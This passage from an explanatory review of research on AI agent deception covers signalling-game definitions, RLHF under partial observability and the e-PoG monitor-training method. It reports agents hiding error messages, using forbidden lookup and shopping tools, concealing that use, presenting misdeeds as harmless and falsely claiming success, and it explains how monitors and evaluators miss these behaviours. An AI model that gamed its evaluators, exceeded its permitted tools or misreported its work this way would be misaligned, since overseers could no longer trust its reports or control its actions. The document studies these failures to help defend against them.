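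The fourth condition is unusual because it excludes a bluff in Kuhn poker between two players who know each other's policies, although the paper also calls poker a canonical example of deception. The paper also applies its definition loosely elsewhere, calling a receiver deceptive for refusing low offers to push them up. The sender in that case is at depth −1 and has no beliefs about the receiver to falsify, so this looks more like ordinary bargaining.

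To measure the harm in the third condition, the paper compares the deceived receiver with one that reasons deeply enough to see through the trick. With the sign changed so that a positive value again means harm, the regret of a receiver at depth $k-1$ is

$$\text{Regret}^t = E_{a \sim \pi_{k+1}(b^t)}\left[u^t(a)\right] - E_{a \sim \pi_{k-1}(b^{t,\dagger})}\left[u^t(a)\right],$$

where $u^t$ is the receiver's payoff, $b^{t,\dagger}$ is its manipulated belief, and $b^t$ is the belief of a receiver two levels deeper. Abdulhai and colleagues' 2024 measure asks how the receiver would have done without the sender, whereas this one asks how it would have done if it had understood the sender.

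In a second example, chance picks one of two games, and only the sender knows which. In each round, the sender picks a row and the receiver picks a column at the same time. Neither player sees the payoffs until the end. The table shows what the sender wins from the receiver.

| Sender plays | Game 1: left | Game 1: middle | Game 1: right | Game 2: left | Game 2: middle | Game 2: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
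| Top | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

A sender at depth −1 assumes that the receiver picks columns at random. In Game 1, top is worth 2 on average and bottom 2/3, so the sender plays top. In Game 2, bottom has the higher average, so the sender plays bottom. A receiver at depth 0 can therefore identify the game from the sender's row and choose the column that loses nothing.

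A sender at depth 1 exploits this inference by playing bottom in Game 1. The receiver infers that this is Game 2, picks left and loses 4. A receiver at depth 2 would detect the deception, pick right and win 2, so the deceived receiver's regret is 6 per round. The sender at depth 1 can't model a receiver that does this and treats its own losses as chance.

Regret in this sense is also zero in the war game, because even a receiver that perfectly understood the sender's policy would hold off after seeing a defence.

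### Noticing that something does not fit

In practice, a receiver can't compare itself with a wiser version of itself. Alon and colleagues therefore estimate regret by how far the receiver's actual reward falls short of what it expected. The shortfall can also be large because of bad luck or an overoptimistic prior belief, but the receiver can calculate it without understanding the trick.

The detector makes two checks on every type of sender that the receiver models. First, it simulates 200 sequences of moves by that type and compresses each with gzip, a file-compression program. Repetitive sequences compress more than varied ones, so a sender that keeps making the same low offer will stand out from random senders. Second, it checks whether the receiver's total reward is in the range that the simulations predict. A type that fails either check is ruled out for the rest of the game. When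 no types are left, the receiver stops relying on its beliefs. In the ultimatum game it refuses every further offer, and in the game with rows and columns it switches to the choice with the best worst case.

Refusing every offer also hurts the receiver, but the sender can predict this response and has a reason to avoid it. In the ultimatum game, senders still pretended to be random, but they had to vary their offers and pay more to do so convincingly. In one example group of settings, the detector cut the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's by more than 40%. Against the sender willing to accept the smallest share, the best settings doubled the receiver's average reward from 0.1 per round. Some other settings cut it by more than half because the receiver broke off the game too soon.

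Even with the most tolerant settings, the detector wrongly rejected a genuinely random sender in nearly half of games, and with the strictest settings it did so in almost every game. The receiver's average reward from random senders fell from an expected 0.5 to about 0.4 under the tolerant settings. The detector can also reject a sender for being more generous than expected, unless its designer sets it to ignore deviations that favor the receiver.

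A naive house buyer could use the same idea. It expects a quarter of its visits to houses with many bathrooms to be wasted. If eight of the first ten are wasted, something is probably wrong, because that would happen by chance only about once in 2,400. The seller may be mentioning bathrooms only when bedrooms are lacking, or builders may have started putting more bathrooms in small houses. Either way, the buyer has good reason to stop inferring many bedrooms from many bathrooms, but it needs to know what the seller says about other houses before it can accuse the seller of deception.

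## Agents whose evaluators see only part of their work

When an agent is trained on an evaluator's judgements, anything that makes its work look better raises its reward. It therefore gains from the evaluator's false belief more directly than a house seller gains from a buyer's, because the seller gains only if the buyer acts on the belief. The evaluator is the receiver here, and usually sees less than the agent does. For example, someone rating a coding assistant may read its summary but not the thousands of lines of logs behind it.

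### Reward for what looks good

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a person compares pairs of the agent's attempts at a task. A program infers from these comparisons how much the person values each attempt, and the agent trains to maximise the inferred value.

In the paper's model, the agent sees the full state. The human sees only an observation $o$ of each attempt and forms a belief $B(s \mid o)$ about the course of events $s$ behind it. If $G(s)$ is the true total reward, the human values what they saw at

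$$\hat G(o) = E_{s \sim B(\cdot \mid o)}\left[G(s)\right],$$

and prefers one attempt to another with a probability that rises with the difference in $\hat G$. If the program wrongly assumes that the human saw everything, it credits each attempt with the value the human imagined. The agent then maximises $J_{\text{obs}}$, its average reward as it appears to the human, instead of its true average reward, $J$.

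The human can err in two directions. The overestimation error $E^+$ is the amount by which an attempt looks better than it was, and the underestimation error $E^-$ is the amount by which it looks worse. Lang and colleagues use their averages, $\bar E^+$ and $\bar E^-$, to define two failures of a policy $\pi$ relative to a reference policy, usually the truly best one:

- Deceptive inflation: $\bar E^+(\pi) > \bar E^+(\pi_{\text{ref}})$ and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) > J_{\text{obs}}(\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The human overrates the agent more, and the agent looks better.
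- Overjustification: $\bar E^-(\pi) < \bar E^-(\pi_{\text{ref}})$ and $J(\pi) < J(\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The human underrates the agent less, but the agent does worse.

Like belief misalignment, these definitions compare a belief with the truth and don't mention intention. Lang and colleagues prove that if each state always produces the same observation, and the policy that looks best is not truly best, it must show at least one of the two failures. The proof rests on the identity

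$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi) = \bar E^+(\pi) - \bar E^-(\pi).$$

If a policy is worse than the best one but looks at least as good to the human evaluator, its apparent value minus its true value is larger than the best policy's. This can happen only if the human overestimates the policy more, or underestimates it less, than the best one.

### A hidden error message

In one of the paper's examples, an agent installs graphics drivers, which is worth 1 point, and can then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. Success is worth 10 points and failure loses 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, but a hidden failure loses 6 points because the human dislikes not being told. The human sees only a log. If CUDA doesn't appear in it, either the agent stopped after installing the drivers or it hid a failure.

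Suppose the installation works half the time, and the human gives each explanation of a silent log a probability of 1/2. The human then values a silent log at −2, the average of 1 and −5.

| After the drivers, the agent... | True average reward | Apparent average reward | Overestimation | Underestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stops | 1 | −2 | 0 | 3 |
| tries CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
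| tries CUDA and hides any error | 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

Logging errors is the best policy, but hiding them looks better to the human evaluator. Training therefore selects a policy that hides errors, which is called deceptive inflation. Hiding loses this advantage once the human assigns a probability above 5/6 to a hidden failure, because a log with no errors then looks worse than one that reports an error. Lang and colleagues trained agents on feedback from a simulated human, and the agents switched policies exactly where the theory predicted.

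Greater suspicion can cause the opposite failure. Suppose the CUDA installation works only one time in ten and the human is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure. The agent should stop after installing the drivers, for a reward of 1, but the human would estimate that reward as −4.4. Trying CUDA and logging the likely error has an average reward of −2.5, both in truth and in the human's estimate, so training selects it. The agent loses 3.5 points of reward to show that it is hiding nothing, which is called overjustification.

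The human in these examples doesn't know the agent's policy. A human who knew that the agent always tried CUDA and hid its errors would know from a silent log that it had failed, and would judge the policy to be exactly as good as it is. Lang and colleagues prove that this holds for any policy if the human knows it and reasons perfectly. Average overestimation is therefore a sign that the evaluator misunderstands the policy, as positive average regret was for the house buyer.

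### Training a monitor against the agent

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, tested a remedy on small language models. They call their framework an evaluation-side partially observable extensive-form game, or e-PoG. It adds two more models to the agent and its ordinary evaluator. Training repeats the following steps:

1. The agent makes several attempts at each task, and the ordinary evaluator scores them.
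2. A monitor reads the whole record of each attempt. It either reports no problem or makes an accusation, which must quote the suspect behaviour, quote the evidence and explain the problem in one sentence.
3. A program checks that the quotations really occur in the record. A verifier, which never changes, then judges whether they support the accusation. It gives a score $v$ from −1 for an invented accusation to 1 for a clearly supported one. A report of no problem scores 0 if the verifier agrees and −1 if the monitor missed something.
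4. The monitor trains on these scores while the agent stays fixed.
5. The updated monitor judges the attempts again, and the agent trains on its task reward minus a penalty, $r - \lambda \max(0, v)$.

When task rewards lie between 0 and 1, setting $\lambda$ above 1 makes a fully supported accusation outweigh any task reward the agent could earn. When rewards have no such limits, the program adjusts $\lambda$ during training.

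Li and colleagues prove that with a perfect verifier and a large enough penalty, every equilibrium has an accurate monitor and an honest agent, provided that some truly best policy is honest. They define deception as whatever a perfect verifier would confirm, so the proof can't settle which behaviour counts as deception. The result still holds if the verifier's errors are smaller than half the reward for a correct accusation. They estimate the error at 0.176 of that reward, but this figure is twice the verifier's average rate of wrong rejections, and the theorem requires the error to stay below the limit on every input.

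They used three tasks:

- In Agentic Role-Playing, a private work log tells the agent that it has already wronged a client, for example by deliberately leaving security holes in a website. The client, who doesn't know this, asks what went wrong.
- In SearchQA, the agent answers factual questions by searching the web and has to state its sources. It can also use a lookup tool that returns the correct answer, although the instructions reserve this tool for internal staff.
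- In WebShop, the agent buys a product that fits a customer's request. Two tools that make this much easier are off limits.

The table gives results for Gemma-3-4B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, in that order.

| | Before training | After training for task reward | After training with e-PoG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing: deception rate (%) | 88.3, 80.9, 69.0 | 93.4, 76.7, 30.9 | 6.3, 9.4, 7.2 |
| SearchQA: forbidden lookup used (%) | 0.2, 0.9, 0.1 | 99.7, 99.9, 100.0 | 0.0, 0.0, 0.0 |
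| SearchQA: lookup used but not disclosed (%) | 0.1, 0.1, 0.0 | 14.6, 7.4, 5.2 | 0.0, 0.0, 0.0 |
| WebShop: forbidden tool calls per episode | 5.17, 1.52, 1.38 | 1.02, 1.05, 1.16 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00 |

Li and colleagues write that training for task success drives deception to nearly 100% in all three tasks. This is true of the forbidden lookups in SearchQA, but in role-playing the deception rate fell for both Qwen models, and in WebShop the number of forbidden calls fell for all three models. The trained WebShop agents still depended on the forbidden tools, since at most 1.6% of their episodes succeeded without them.

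The results of e-PoG are more consistent. In SearchQA and WebShop, agents that had already learned to use the forbidden tools almost stopped using them after training with e-PoG. They also learned to do the work properly. Qwen3-8B answered 47.4% of questions correctly without the lookup, compared with 33.2% before any training, and made 85.9% of purchases successfully without forbidden tools, compared with none. A smaller monitor, Qwen2.5-3B, worked about as well on this agent.

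### What each rate contains

An agent that takes an action its evaluator never sees is exploiting partial observability. The evaluator doesn't know about the action, just as a guard doesn't know about a thief who walks past in shadow. An agent that denies taking the action gives the evaluator a false belief, which is misdirection if the agent gains by it. Li and colleagues call both deception, and their monitor's instructions cover misleading statements, concealment and violations of explicit rules relevant to trust.

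The WebShop rate contains only unseen actions. It counts tool calls and takes no account of anything the agent tells the customer.

SearchQA is the only task that measures use of a forbidden lookup separately from failure to disclose it. After ordinary training, the agents used the lookup in almost every episode, but they failed to disclose it in only 5% to 15%. In the rest, the source statement revealed it. One agent wrote that the insider lookup had supplied another name for high-fructose corn syrup. Anyone who read that answer would have known about the violation, but the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct.

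Even in the undisclosed cases, an agent may say nothing false. In one of the paper's examples, an agent had to say whether two universities were in the same country. It found both locations by ordinary search and also used the lookup, but cited only the search results. Those results supported the answer, but the omission would lead a reader to assume that the agent had used only permitted tools.

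Ordinary training also gave the agents no reason to hide the lookup, because the reward did not depend on the source statement. The omissions in that condition are therefore probably a by-product, perhaps of a habit of citing search results. Retraining the agents with a reward that also depends on a reader's opinion of the source statement would show whether omissions become more common when they can increase the reward.

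In role-playing, the rate covers only what the agent reports, because the work log supplies the misdeed and the agent chooses only what to tell the client. The evaluator is a reward model that receives the whole transcript, including the private log. Li and colleagues still call this partial observability because the reward model may fail to tell an honest answer from a plausible evasion. But that is a failure of judgement, since the log is hidden only from the client.

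The role-playing rate also combines several kinds of report, and the paper does not give the formula. Another model, GPT-5.6-sol, judged whether the agent confessed, stated something false, blamed an innocent cause or made its motive sound harmless. After ordinary training, Qwen3-8B confessed 87.2% of the time and stated something false only 4.4% of the time, but it made its motive sound harmless 61.7% of the time. Its overall rate of 30.9% therefore mostly reflects reports that made the motive sound harmless.

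Lang and colleagues don't separate unseen actions from false reports either. They assume that what the human sees depends only on the state of the environment, which leaves reports out. They give the example of an AI system that manages someone's assets and falsely assures the owner that the assets are growing, a case their assumption excludes.

The agent that hides the error message removes something the human would otherwise have read, so it does more than act out of sight, even though it reports nothing false. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) defines an observation-interfering action as one that leaves the human with a less informative observation than another available action would. Hiding the error is concealment, and it also counts as deception by Sobel's definition, since logging the error would have revealed the truth.

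Other recent studies compare reports with independent records. *MCAIR* (2026) compares whether an agent completed its task with whether its final report claims or implies that it did. The paper calls a report that overstates the result unfaithful, but doesn't treat the mismatch as evidence of intentional deception. In *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026), agents ran planted code in 62 trials. They showed awareness of a risk at some point in 46 of these trials but mentioned the security issue in only 13 final reports. Some of those 13 falsely denied that the code had run, so a measure that only checked whether a report mentioned the issue would have counted these denials as disclosure.

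### Whether the difference matters

One position is that the difference between an unseen action and a false report does not matter. The evaluator gives too high a score in either case, and training reinforces whatever led to it. Overestimation error is the same size whether the human wrongly assumed that the agent followed the rules or the agent told them so. Silence can also work as a report, because a rater who receives a finished answer will normally assume that the agent found it by permitted means. An agent that relies on this assumption may not need to lie.

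This is a reasonable view of the harm, since someone who pays for a faulty installation loses as much either way, but it is a less convincing guide to what to do about that harm.

The opposing position is that unseen actions call for wider observation, while false reports call for penalties. The tasks used by Li and colleagues illustrate this. In SearchQA, a penalty for false or incomplete source statements would have left at least 85% of the forbidden lookups unpunished, because the agents had disclosed them. An evaluator that read the record of tool calls and deducted points for each forbidden lookup would have caught them all. In role-playing, wider observation would not help, because the reward model already has the private log. It needs to recognise misleading answers and penalise them.

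Treating deception and the exploitation of hidden information as one can hide a remedy's side effects. Li and colleagues tested a version of their method in which the monitor didn't learn. Qwen3-4B still used the forbidden lookup in 97.3% of episodes, but undisclosed use rose from 7.4% under ordinary training to 48.5%. With Gemma, lookups fell by about half while undisclosed use rose from 14.6% to 25.6%. Both rates fell for Qwen3-8B. Someone who saw only the lookup rates would conclude that this monitor had done little for Qwen3-4B and a lot of good for Gemma, and would miss the increase in concealment in both models.

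The two remedies overlap. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports that agents falsely claimed success in 3% of cases where an independent process could verify their actions, compared with 44% to 52% elsewhere. This suggests that wider observation can also reduce false reports, although the tasks compared were of different kinds and may differ in other ways. Penalising a false report also requires a record showing that it is false.

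When wider observation is impractical, designers can try to correct for what the evaluator missed. Lang and colleagues gave the learning program an accurate model of what the simulated human saw and believed. In three of four test settings, the agent then learned the best policy, which ordinary training had missed, though they attribute one of these successes to luck. In the fourth, the agent still hid its errors. There, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was suppressing errors, so no one can tell from the human's choices whether the human values those two cases differently.

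They also suggest combining a few full observations, which are hard to obtain, with many easier partial ones, or letting the human question the agent about what it did. Questioning would uncover unseen actions only if the agent answered truthfully, so the evaluator would first have to deal with false reports.

The success of e-PoG doesn't show which remedy matters more, because it uses both. Its monitor sees the full record, and its penalty covers forbidden actions as well as misleading reports. Li and colleagues also didn't compare it with a simple deduction for each forbidden tool call. The software already recorded these calls, but Li's team used the records only to measure results because they wanted a method that doesn't need a list of bad actions in advance.

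Researchers could test the remedies separately in SearchQA by training one group of agents with a penalty only for using the lookup and another with a penalty only for failing to disclose its use. If the difference between the remedies doesn't matter, both groups should learn to behave in much the same way. If it does, the second group should keep using the lookup and learn to disclose it every time.
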